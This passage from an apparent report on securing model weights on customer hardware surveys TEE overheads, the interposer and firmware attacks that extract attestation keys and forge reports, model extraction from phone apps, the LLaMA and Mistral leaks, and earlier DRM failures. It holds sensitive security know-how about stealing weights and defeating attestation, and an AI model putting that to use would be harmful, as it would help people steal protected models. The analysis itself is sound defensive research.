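*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, reports that some of the structures that control the command queue are in unprotected memory that the host can reach. It warns that an attacker might be able to redirect the accelerator to malicious commands, but it does not present a working attack. Yin and Wang found that on the B300, the host runs the software that configures the network between accelerators, and that a customer's virtual machine cannot yet verify that software or the routes it has set. A developer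 shipping a model too large for one accelerator would therefore rely on a component that attestation does not cover.

### The cost in speed

The protection reduces the host's computing capacity. Nvidia describes performance with confidential computing as nearly identical to performance without it, at "up to 98%". In its own measurements, on a B300 system running a model with 397 billion weights, throughput (the amount of text produced per second) fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, so the 2 per cent loss implied by the 98 per cent figure is near the favourable end of the range.

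Other measurements vary far more. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found losses of about 1 to 3 per cent on well-configured B200 systems, but 30 to 40 per cent with some standard software. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27 per cent on a B300. Yin's company, Phala, also works in confidential computing, so neither pair had an obvious motive to exaggerate the losses. Yin and Wang mostly ran each test once, which is enough to show a large loss but not to determine its exact size. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich with support from Intel, found losses of 4 to 8 per cent on an H100 running a small model.

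| Measured by | System and work | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300, model with 397 billion weights, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering questions, tuned software | About 1–3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software that issues commands one by one | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, answering questions, common inference software | 13–27% of throughput |
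| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, model with 7 billion weights | 4–8% of throughput |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel central processors without an accelerator | Under 10% of throughput, under 20% added latency |

The accelerator calculates about as fast with protection on as with it off. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, so it depends on how often the software moves data or commands across an encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12 microseconds for every command sent to the accelerator. They wrote a test program that imitates a language model and sends about 181 commands for each step. With protection on, each step took 2.41 times as long. When they sent the commands to the accelerator all at once, each step took 1.04 times as long.

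Yin and Wang traced their losses to another feature of inference software, which copies data while the accelerator calculates in order to save time. The protected connection handles these copies one after another, so they do not overlap with the calculation, and attempting the overlap adds delay. Changing one setting recovered 57 per cent of the loss in one test. The relative loss also grows as accelerators get faster. The same software lost about 10 per cent on a slower Blackwell card and about 26 per cent on the B300, which calculates faster but has no faster an encrypted connection.

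Confidential computing can add 10 to 20 per cent to latency, the range sceptics may have in mind. On Intel's central processors, Chrapek and colleagues kept added latency under 20 per cent in most configurations, though spreading a model over two processors could push the overhead of TDX to almost 24 per cent. Delays on an accelerator can grow much more under some loads. When Yin and Wang's server had to keep fetching saved conversations from main memory, the delay before the first piece of an answer rose by 131 per cent. The setting that helped throughput reduced the increase to 2 per cent.

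Loading the weights shows the same difference between hardware and software. In Yin and Wang's tests, protection cut the transfer rate to a B300 from 55 to 11 GB per second, so a 140 GB weight file would take about 12 seconds instead of 2.5. Yet a smaller file took 287 seconds to load with the default program, and 8.4 seconds after Yin and Wang rewrote the program to use several protected connections at once.

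To do the same work, a customer must buy about 8 per cent more accelerators if throughput falls by 7.5 per cent, and 37 per cent more if it falls by 27 per cent. A customer running the model in its own building also benefits less from the protection than a cloud customer, since it has no outside operator to guard against. The developer may have to lower its price to compensate.

### Phones and small devices

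Phones have had a TEE, Arm's TrustZone, for years. Running the whole model inside TrustZone would keep the plaintext away from the ordinary kernel, which Thistle's guarded buffer does not do, but this is difficult on a phone. A model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits each needs 8 GB, a large part of a phone's memory, and TrustZone systems normally reserve their memory when the phone starts. They also usually can't use the phone's AI accelerator.

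*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It takes memory from the ordinary system when the user asks a question and returns it afterwards. A simple version of this would add 11.6 seconds before the first word of the answer, because the phone has to free the memory, read the encrypted weights from storage and decrypt them. A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM removes most of this delay by fetching and decrypting the next part of the weights while the phone calculates with the current one.

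TZ-LLM splits the accelerator's driver in two so that the ordinary system and TrustZone can share the accelerator. The ordinary system keeps the part that schedules work and manages power, which is most of the original driver's roughly 60,000 lines. A new driver of about 1,000 lines inside TrustZone takes over the accelerator whenever a protected job is due and starts the job. The smaller driver leaves much less trusted code for an attacker to find bugs in.

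The researchers built TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi, a small development board with an Arm processor, and tested it with several models of up to 8 billion weights. The first piece of an answer took 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer on average than without TrustZone, depending on the model and task, and text generation was 1.3 to 4.9 per cent slower. The unprotected system used the same technique for loading weights in stages, so the comparison fairly measures how much the protection slows the model. The paper also reports improvements, often larger, such as a 90.9 per cent shorter wait, but these are relative to a basic TrustZone design without the accelerator.

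These tests measured speed, so the case for TZ-LLM's security depends on its design. TZ-LLM assumes an attacker who controls the phone's ordinary operating system and can direct its devices to read memory, which includes an owner who has gained administrative access. It also assumes that TrustZone, the small driver and the inference program are trustworthy. It excludes side channels, and it excludes physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not require the memory to be encrypted. A phone's owner has unlimited physical access to it. Most owners lack the equipment and skill to tap its memory, but someone who wants to sell a copied model needs to do so on only one phone.

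### Attacks through the memory slot

TEEs on server processors encrypt the data they store in main memory so that someone who taps the connection between the processor and the memory sees only ciphertext. Three attacks published in 2025 defeated this protection using an interposer, a small circuit board that goes between a memory module and its slot.

All three attacks exploit a shortcut in the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, for two of them, that if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Someone watching the connection can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and build a dictionary of the ciphertexts whose meaning they have worked out. The dictionary is of little use for reading weights directly, because a 16-byte block of ciphertext holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible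 combinations to list. But a cryptographic key can leak through the pattern of a few predictable values, and one key can be enough to obtain the weights.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Keys that SGX protects, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Reading and writing of memory that SGX protects |
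| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD protected machine |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) compares the costs of the first two attacks. WireTap only reads traffic on the connection. Battering RAM interferes with that traffic so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker reach protected data through the wrong address. KU Leuven says Battering RAM needs only limited access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker might have, and leaves no trace.

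The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to recent AI servers. The team built its interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, aiming to correct an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. The attack also requires control of the host's operating system kernel and takes three minutes, according to a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A host that owns its server already controls the kernel and can take as long as it likes. The single H100 that Chrapek and colleagues used costs around $30,000, so the equipment would be a minor expense for anyone able to run a large model, though the expertise would probably cost more.

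Chuang and colleagues took an Intel machine with all current updates and extracted the key used to authenticate its attestation reports. They could then sign a report describing any software, using any processor and no TEE. This defeats the key broker's check at the fifth step. A dishonest host could claim to be running the developer's approved software in closed memory, receive the decryption key for the weights on an ordinary machine, and decrypt them there. It could also perform the physical attack on a spare server and leave the one the developer knows about untouched.

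Nvidia's attestation did not prevent this. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from an accelerator in a different computer as their own, and ran workloads with no TEE protection while passing Nvidia's check. They attacked a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, not a developer's secret weights, but the developer's broker would depend on the same kinds of evidence.

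The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, but that report came out in the same month as the attack, and outsiders would find it hard to notice the theft of weights on a host's own premises. This difficulty also limits the value of revocation, because the broker can reject a stolen attestation key only after someone discovers the theft.

### How the chipmakers replied

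Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, but did not dispute that the attacks work. Intel stated that its memory encryption gives limited protection of confidentiality, and none of integrity, against attackers with physical access, and that it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel took the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement and named its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice about a related method that members of the Battering RAM team had reported.

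Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have a mode that checks memory integrity. Intel says this mode gives additional protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM, but makes no such claim about attacks that only observe memory traffic, such as TEE.fail.

A complete fix requires new processors. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers resisted this class of attack because it changed the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, server chips omit this feature so that the protected memory could grow from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing chips with an update. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect attacks through the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

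The chipmakers designed these products for cloud computing, where the exclusion is reasonable. A cloud customer worries about other customers and about the provider's software and staff, and the provider locks its buildings and monitors who opens a server. When a developer ships weights to a customer, the party it wants to keep out has physical access to the hardware, so the exclusion applies to the most capable opponent in the developer's threat model.

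### Attacks that need only software

Some attacks on TEEs require no physical access to the server. In 2026, Tom's Hardware described Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP by a host that controls the motherboard's firmware. The host can read the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. AMD's threat model does cover this attacker, because it treats the firmware as untrusted. The result is as bad for a developer as a physical attack, because the host could read any plaintext weights in memory and use a forged report to obtain the key.

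*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. The researchers took control of the chip's security processor and extracted the secret seed from which it derives its attestation keys. A developer normally responds to a known flaw by refusing machines that lack the latest updates. But an attacker who holds the seed can also derive the key for an updated version, and so make the machine appear to have updates it lacks.

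Makers can often repair software flaws, as they did after an earlier attack by the Battering RAM team. The broker can also require a newer processor, which at least excludes Milan. But a developer cannot recall weights it has shipped, so a host can keep the encrypted file for years and wait for a flaw in hardware it already owns. If the broker has stopped releasing keys to that hardware by then, the host cannot get the key. But a host that is still running the model under licence when the flaw becomes public already has the key in its machine.

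### Checking where the machine is

Attestation does not show who can open the server, so some users of TEEs have started to check its location as well. Chuang and colleagues describe two methods that several blockchain services are building, having previously relied on TEEs in the hands of strangers. One verifies that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre, and the other accepts only processors on a list of machines known to be in secure places. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify the machines they control by the certificates they hold for them. *TEE Anchor*, a paper on organisations endorsing TEEs, also reports that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better.

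A list of approved processors would help a developer somewhat even on a customer's premises. The host could no longer use an attestation key extracted from a spare server, and would have to attack the machine it had registered. The attack would take a production server out of service for a time, and the developer might notice the gap in that server's renewals.

Location checks help more if the customer does not need the machine in its own building. A Turkish bank that must keep its data in Turkey could use a domestic data centre run by a third party, which would guard the hardware against both the bank and the developer. If a customer insists on using its own premises, the developer would have to arrange for sealed cabinets, cameras or visits by the developer's inspectors. AWS staff already look after the Claude machines on customers' premises and could do some of this. If the customer buys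 and runs a server alone, nobody else is there to see the cabinet opened.

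## What happened to weights already shipped to devices and customers

Most of the weights that developers have put on other people's machines were not protected by a trusted execution environment. Phone apps are the easiest to study, because anyone can download an app and take it apart. Far fewer leaks of large language models are publicly known, and the two best-known ones came from people the developer had trusted.

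### The first large count of phone apps

For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their first tool unpacked each app and looked for machine-learning software and model files. It then measured each model file's entropy, or how random its contents look, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score close to 8, while unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The tool counted a file as encrypted if it scored about 7.99 or more.

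The researchers found models in 1,468 apps, and 602 (41 per cent) left them unencrypted. Anyone could copy those models by downloading and unpacking the app. In the 360 store, 66 per cent of apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59 per cent in Tencent's store and 26 per cent on Google Play. The 360 store supplied more than three quarters of the apps with models, so the 41 per cent figure mostly reflects the Chinese market. Many of those apps used face-recognition models licensed from specialist companies such as SenseTime, which lose business if someone copies the model from a customer's app. More than 79 per cent of the apps built on SenseTime's software had encrypted models.

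To test the encryption, the researchers installed apps on their own phones, used the feature that relied on the model, and searched the app's memory for the decrypted weights. They tried this on 82 apps, got the model to run in 29 and extracted it from 18. The paper gives the success rate as 66 per cent, but 18 out of 29 is 62 per cent. Many of the other 53 apps required a local phone number or bank account before they would run the model, so those failures are weak evidence about the protection. The researchers chose the Chinese apps partly because their models were popular, so 62 per cent is not an estimate of the rate for all encrypted models. That popularity also meant that the 18 extracted models appeared, with the same protection, in 347 apps.

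Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and allowed two hours per app. The easiest extractions took less than an hour. Face++, another seller of face-recognition models, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year to license its software for offline use on any number of devices. The researchers estimated that developing a comparable model would cost about $770,000, nearly all of it to pay five engineers for a year. That estimate is rough, but even the cheapest licence cost far more than a few hours of a specialist's time.

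Additional layers of encryption did not prevent extraction. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into a single file and encrypted that file too. Another app encrypted both its models and the code that ran them. The researchers recovered plaintext weights from both apps, as expected from the plaintext argument. In most of the successful extractions, the decrypted weights stayed in memory after the app had finished using them, so erasing them sooner would at least have shortened the exposure.

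The researchers contacted 12 companies whose apps had leaked models, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those two was waiting for hardware that could do so. Lack of encryption therefore doesn't always mean a developer considered its model worthless.

### Later counts of Android apps

Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, started with 427,471 free apps that were on Google Play in September 2021. They identified 2,207 that seemed to run models on the phone, and kept 1,511 after checking them by hand. These apps contained 15,435 models, of which 61 per cent were in plaintext and 2 per cent were encrypted. The other 37 per cent were in custom formats that common machine-learning programs cannot read.

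Without copying the weights, their tool found the parts of each app that load the model and pass it data, then called those parts with inputs the researchers had chosen. The app's own code handled any licence check, decryption or unusual file format. This worked in 1,250 of the 1,511 apps, or 83 per cent. The tool succeeded with 92 per cent of the apps that used custom formats, 68 per cent of those with plaintext models and 45 per cent of those with encrypted ones. A custom format is unlikely to make a model easier to misuse than plaintext, so much of the difference probably came from how well the tool handled each app's code. When the researchers examined 50 of the failures, they mostly found limitations in their own tools.

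The developer of such an app no longer controls how the model is used, even if nobody has copied the weights. An attacker can collect unlimited answers from the model and use them to train an imitation. Ren and colleagues did this with a smile-detection model, using its answers for up to 24,000 photographs of faces. They then altered photographs to fool the imitation. The more answers they had used to train it, the more often these photographs also fooled the original model.

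More recently, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 that contained models in TFLite, Google's file format for running models on phones. Of the 1,366 models in those apps, 1,345 were in plaintext and 21 were encrypted. The researchers extracted all the plaintext models and 19 of the encrypted ones. Sun and colleagues' earlier tool recovered 7 of the same 21, partly because it could miss the descriptions of inputs and outputs that a model needs to run properly. The 81 per cent success rate in the *THEMIS* summary is for adding ownership marks to the models in an app, not for extracting them.

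| Survey | Apps examined | Apps with models | Unencrypted | Result against encrypted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 from Google Play and two Chinese stores | 1,468 | 41% of apps with models | Extracted 18 of the 29 they got to run |
| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 from Google Play | 1,511 tested | 61% of models in plaintext, 37% in custom formats | Used the models in 38 of 85 apps without copying the weights |
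| Huang and colleagues | 63,121 from Google Play | 403, TFLite only | 98% of models | Extracted 19 of 21 |

The 41 per cent figure counts apps and the 98 per cent figure counts models, and they cover different stores and file formats, so the rise does not show that protection got worse. On Google Play alone, Sun and colleagues found that 74 per cent of apps with models left them unencrypted. But the newer figures give no sign that encryption has become common there.

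The oldest figures are still cited as if they were current. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, cites the first survey's figures of 41 and 66 per cent, which describe apps from 2020 or earlier. In *SoK* (2026), Huang, Zheng and colleagues review attacks and defences for AI on phones and conclude that existing defences still give only partial protection.

### Models built into Apple's systems

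Phones also contain models that belong to the operating system. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from Apple's systems for phones, tablets, computers and televisions, mostly from system images that Apple distributes publicly. The models did jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery would finish charging. The researchers found plaintext weights in 368 files (32 per cent), and converted 155 compiled models into a form that standard tools can run.

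The other 68 per cent may not have been encrypted. The researchers' analysis tool recognised no encryption in any of the file formats, but the automatic scan could not interpret every file. The researchers counted a model once for each Apple system it appeared on, so the figure of 368 includes duplicates.

Apple seals the part of the disk that holds many of these models, and the device verifies the seal when it starts. This prevents lasting changes to the files but does not stop anyone from reading them. Apple may have decided that such small models did not need to be secret. Agyemang and colleagues reported other problems to Apple, which replied that those problems did not cross a security boundary. The researchers did not ask Apple about the plaintext weights.

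The survey does not show how well Apple protects its 20-billion-weight language model. The separate weight files in the inventory totaled about 0.8 GB, which is too small to include the full model, since it would take up 2.5 GB even at one bit per weight.

### From phone apps to language models on servers

The surveys are good evidence of how often developers leave weights unencrypted in apps, and they show that simple analysis often defeats encryption when the weights are decrypted to run the model. They don't measure theft, since researchers did the extracting in every successful test. The number of unencrypted models doesn't show how many are stolen either, because thieves may ignore an unencrypted model in an unpopular app and several may target the same encrypted one.

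One result in the first survey suggests actual misuse. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies contained the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They thought this indicated a high chance of illegal use. But some of those companies could have had a common owner or an arrangement with the seller, so we can't tell from the licence files alone how many were using the models illegally.

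The success rates also do not give even a rough rate for large language models on customers' servers, because some differences between phones and servers favor the attacker and others favor the developer. The models extracted in the first survey were at most about 20 MB, so an app could hold a whole model in one block of memory. A 140 GB model is about 7,000 times larger and has to be split across several accelerators, which makes a complete copy harder to assemble. But a customer that administers its own server starts with more control than a phone's owner normally has, and can spend months instead of two hours. A server customer has also signed a contract and has something to lose, whereas an app developer does not know who has downloaded its app.

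### LLaMA and the approved researchers

For large language models, the public evidence consists of individual leaks. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion weights. It gave researchers access to the weights case by case, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. These researchers downloaded unencrypted files and ran the models on their own machines. The controls were the approval process and the licence, and no software on the researchers' machines stopped them from making copies.

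On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. At 16 bits per weight, the four models totaled about 235 GB. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send parts of it to others, so Meta could not stop the distribution by shutting down one server. Meta did not publicly name the person responsible.

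Meta sent the software-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice against a program that downloaded the leaked weights, but copies continued to circulate and the company could not recover them. Within about a week of the leak, a volunteer programmer released llama.cpp, which could run the smaller models on a laptop. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, criticised Meta's safeguards in a letter to its chief executive. In July, Meta changed its policy and released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

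The number of recipients probably mattered as much as how well they were vetted. If a developer gives weights to 1,000 recipients, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent. With ten such recipients, it is 1 per cent. A developer that sells installations to a few large companies is therefore less likely to have a leak than one that approves many researchers, even if the recipients are equally trustworthy.

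### Mistral and the early-access customer

In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-weight language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only through its paid service. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was his company's and wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it.

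Mensch said the leaked model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly" to customers. The leaked copy had coarsely rounded weights and carried a watermark, which can help trace a copy. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer, and he did not name the customer or the employee.

Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Mensch left a comment there suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting the company. Other users converted the weights back to 16 bits and built new models from them. The conversion made the weights easier to modify but could not restore the precision lost in rounding. Mistral could respond mildly because it already had newer models to sell. A developer whose best current model leaked, or whose model was dangerous if misused, would have had much more at stake.

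In his account, Mensch mentions no technical controls on the customer's machines and does not say whether the employee had the administrative access needed to bypass file rules. The leak shows that a customer's employee can release weights even though the customer may not want this, but it does not show whether interception would have prevented the release. The LLaMA case does not test interception either, because recipients were allowed to copy the files onto their own machines.

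There seems to be no confirmed public case of a closed language model leaking from a customer-run installation in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few such installations existed until recently.

### Cases that leave no public record

The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model became known because somebody posted the weights where anyone could download them. A company that copied a model to avoid paying for it would have good reason to keep quiet, as would a state that wanted the model for its own use. Public cases therefore over-represent people who want to share weights, compared with the hosts that would gain most from secret copies. The developer may never learn of a secret theft, and if it does, it may prefer to settle privately with the customer because an announcement could worry investors and other customers.

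Successful protection is just as hard to observe. If a customer runs a model for three years without copying it, there is nothing to report. An outsider cannot tell whether the protection worked, the customer never tried to bypass it, or the customer made a copy that nobody noticed. Developers rarely publish how many installations they have or what protects each one, so outsiders cannot calculate a leak rate from the two known leaks.

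A related problem is that the app surveys may underrepresent the most careful developers, which would make protection look somewhat weaker than it is. Ren and colleagues assumed that common tools could unpack the apps they studied, so their results do not cover the most heavily protected apps. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no model, presumably because these apps download the model later, and could not assess how they protect it. The extraction rates, however, make protection look stronger than it is where a simple tool failed but a more patient attacker would have succeeded.

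## The record of earlier copy-protection systems

Copy protection for music, films and games has left a much fuller public record than protection for model weights, because people who break it usually publish the result. Like AI developers, record companies, film studios and games publishers wanted buyers to use a work on machines the buyers owned without copying it.

### Sony BMG's music CDs

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG was selling music CDs that installed software on Windows computers to intercept requests to read the disc. This is the closest precedent for intercepting reads of model weights. Sony BMG could not encrypt the music because the discs had to play in ordinary CD players. Instead, the software let one approved program read the music and gave every other program corrupted audio.

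In 2006, Halderman and Felten, in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, took apart the two systems that Sony BMG had bought from outside companies. XCP was on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax was on 37 Sony titles and over 20 million discs. Both worked in roughly the same way:

1. When the user inserted a protected disc, Windows automatically ran an installer, which put one or more drivers into the kernel.
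2. From then on, the software examined each new disc for a sign that it was protected. MediaMax looked for an inaudible watermark about five seconds into a track.
3. If the disc was protected, the driver watched for requests to read the music.
4. The vendor's own player got clean audio through a private interface.
5. For any other program, the driver altered the audio on its way back from the disc. XCP substituted random noise, and MediaMax made the disc sound badly scratched.

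XCP and MediaMax were both well placed to control reads from a disc, but they worked only while the computer's owner left them installed. Installing XCP required administrator privileges or nearly the same powers, so anyone who could install it could also remove it. MediaMax's protection was a single driver that standard Windows tools could delete. XCP was harder to remove because its filter drivers sat between Windows and the disc drive, and removing them carelessly could stop the computer from starting. Even so, Halderman and Felten thought that someone could easily automate the removal.

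Users could also avoid the interception without removing anything. The installer did not run if they had switched off the Windows feature that started it, and it never ran automatically on Macs or Linux computers. On Windows, the music was unprotected while the installer waited for the user to accept a licence. XCP tried to prevent copying during this wait by checking for nearly 200 known copying programs and ejecting the disc if one stayed open. It recognised them by name, so renaming a program defeated the check. MediaMax instead installed its driver before showing the licence, and left it on the computer even if the user declined.

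The approved players also limited how many copies a user could make of each album, typically to three. They stored the count on the user's computer and did not check it against a server. A user could therefore make unlimited copies by saving the machine's state before making a copy and restoring it afterwards.

To discourage removal, XCP installed a rootkit, software that hides itself by altering the information the operating system reports. It changed four of the system calls that Windows programs use to list files, running processes and settings, so that the lists omitted any item whose name began with a certain prefix. Because the rootkit did not check whether an item belonged to XCP, at least two malicious programs were able to hide on people's computers by using the prefix. The altered calls also checked for errors less carefully than the originals, so an ordinary program could crash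 the machine.

Mark Russinovich, a programmer who was testing a rootkit detector, found XCP on his own computer and published his discovery on 31 October 2005. Other researchers soon found that MediaMax set its file permissions so loosely that any user of a computer could replace its program with malicious code, which would run the next time somebody played a protected disc. Both players reported which album the customer was playing to a company server, and none of the discs came with an uninstaller. Sony BMG then released uninstallers, but Halderman and Felten found that the original web versions left behind a component that let any malicious website run its own code on the computer.

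Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs. Customers filed class actions, and Texas sued the company. In January 2007 Sony BMG settled with the US Federal Trade Commission and agreed to pay customers up to $150 for damage done to their computers when they tried to remove the software.

Halderman and Felten attribute much of this to differences between the record company and its suppliers. The suppliers were small firms with little reputation to lose, and having their software on more computers made it easier to sell to other record companies. Sony BMG had a valuable brand and probably did not know in detail what the software did. The suppliers could therefore take risks that would mostly harm Sony BMG.

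Nobody measured how many copies the discs prevented. Halderman and Felten doubted that Sony BMG had ever expected to keep its songs off file-sharing networks, where every commercially valuable song appeared by its release date. They thought the company wanted to reduce copying between friends and to charge for other uses, such as moving songs to a portable player. Little evidence shows whether the discs achieved this narrower aim. Many users probably never tried to get round the software, but Sony BMG itself told customers who wanted the music on an Apple iPod how to make unprotected copies. Halderman and Felten concluded that the systems resisted attack no better than earlier, simpler ones.

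### From DVD keys to protected video hardware

Film studios could encrypt their discs because they introduced the DVD and its players together. The Content Scramble System (CSS), which dates from 1996, gave each licensed maker of players a secret key. Every disc had its own key and carried many copies of it, each encrypted with a different maker's key, so that any licensed player could unlock one. The disc's key decrypted further keys, which decrypted the film. The studios assumed that owners could not extract the key from a player. This was fairly safe for a sealed hardware player, but companies also sold player software for PCs, whose owners could examine it.

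In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a software DVD player, and Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The keys were only 40 bits long, so a computer testing a million keys a second could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possibilities in less than 13 days. Flaws in the cipher soon reduced that work enough that people could decrypt discs without a stolen key. The studios could not change the discs and players they had already sold.

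Film companies won a US court order against a magazine that had posted and linked to DeCSS, while Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen. The program continued to circulate. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, used CSS as its model of a "break-once, break everywhere" system, in which knowledge gained from breaking one copy works on all the others. The paper noted that the code had spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, and that DVDs had sold far better than the industry expected. The sales alone do not show how much CSS contributed, but it may have helped by persuading studios to release their films, and its licence kept mainstream manufacturers from selling players that copied discs.

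The system for high-definition discs, introduced in 2006, used a stronger cipher with longer keys and let the licensing body stop a compromised player from opening future discs. Within months, people were reading keys from the memory of software players on PCs. The stronger cipher did not prevent this attack, as expected from the plaintext argument. The licensing body withdrew the affected keys and made users update their players, but attackers then extracted new keys.

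Microsoft tried to block access to that memory with the Protected Media Path, which arrived with Windows Vista in 2007. Windows played protected films inside a special process whose memory other programs could not read, even when an administrator ran them. It checked the signatures of the components in that process and could require the film to be encrypted on its way to the graphics card and the screen. It also checked the software running in the kernel and stopped playing the film if it found an unverified driver there.

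The Protected Media Path let owners load any drivers they chose, but some choices meant losing access to the films. Sony BMG's software, by contrast, had depended on owners leaving Windows alone. The Protected Media Path's weakness was that Windows checked itself. If an owner got code into the kernel without triggering the check, for example through a flaw in a signed driver, that code could interfere with the protected process or falsify the check's result. In 2007 the programmer Alex Ionescu released a tool that used a driver to add or remove this kind of protection from any process.

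Video companies have since moved the keys into hardware. Google's Widevine, which many streaming services use, has a software version and a stronger version in which a trusted execution environment decrypts and processes the video. Services commonly reserve their highest resolutions for devices with the stronger version. In 2019 the researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken the software version, but his method gave access only to the lower resolutions.

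Hardware keys also make it harder to use a break of one device to break the rest. If each device has its own key and somebody extracts one, the service can refuse that device and continue to serve the others. This works less well when many devices depend on a shared secret. In 2010 someone published the master key for HDCP, the system that encrypts video on its way to a screen, and Intel, HDCP's developer, confirmed that the key was genuine. Replacing the key would have meant replacing the screens and players already in people's homes.

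Dependence on hardware also harms paying customers. Ultra HD Blu-ray discs play on a PC only if its processor has Intel's SGX, which Intel dropped from its newer desktop processors, so some people who upgraded their computers could no longer play discs they owned. Hardware protection has reduced the number of people who can extract a film themselves, but copies of films and series in the highest resolutions still appear on pirate sites, and most people who want a pirated copy can download one that someone else extracted.

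### Denuvo and its 2026 bypass

Denuvo, which protects PC games, has the more modest aim of delaying pirated copies by weeks or months. Publishers pay for this delay because they make most of a game's sales soon after release. Denuvo first appeared in 2014 with the football game FIFA 15. Its current owner, Irdeto, knows that it cannot defeat piracy altogether, according to TorrentFreak, a news site about piracy.

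Denuvo ties each copy of a game to a particular computer. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how it fingerprints the hardware, limits the number of activations and requires the game to contact Denuvo's servers from time to time. Checks buried in the game's code confirm that it is running on the right computer. Biddle and colleagues wrote in 2002 that this kind of protection needs a machine identity that users cannot easily fake and checks that they cannot easily remove. They believed it was more achievable than protecting music or films, because the program does not have to hide a key, but added that people had broken every such system by then.

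For most of Denuvo's history, crackers (people who remove copy protection from software) had to find and disable its checks one game at a time, which could take months. They defeated the protection on Resident Evil 7 within five days of its release in 2017, but the protection on Assassin's Creed Shadows, released in March 2025, lasted about a year. Tom's Hardware judges that Denuvo stayed ahead of crackers more often than not, partly because few people had both the skill and the patience to do the work for free.

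The new method instead targeted the machine's identity. A hypervisor running beneath Windows gives false answers to Denuvo's checks so that they accept an unlicensed copy. VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker* dates the method to the end of 2025. By 31 March 2026, TorrentFreak had reported that a pirated copy of Resident Evil Requiem came out within hours of the official release, and that Crimson Desert and Life is Strange: Reunion had also been cracked on their first day.

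Soon afterwards, Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* reported that pirates could obtain every PC game known to use Denuvo, except a few virtual-reality titles that lacked a proper release. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* limits the claim to single-player games outside virtual reality. The claim comes from the piracy community's own list, which counts bypasses as well as complete removals. Anyone can run a game normally once Denuvo has been completely removed, but the bypass required a good deal from its users.

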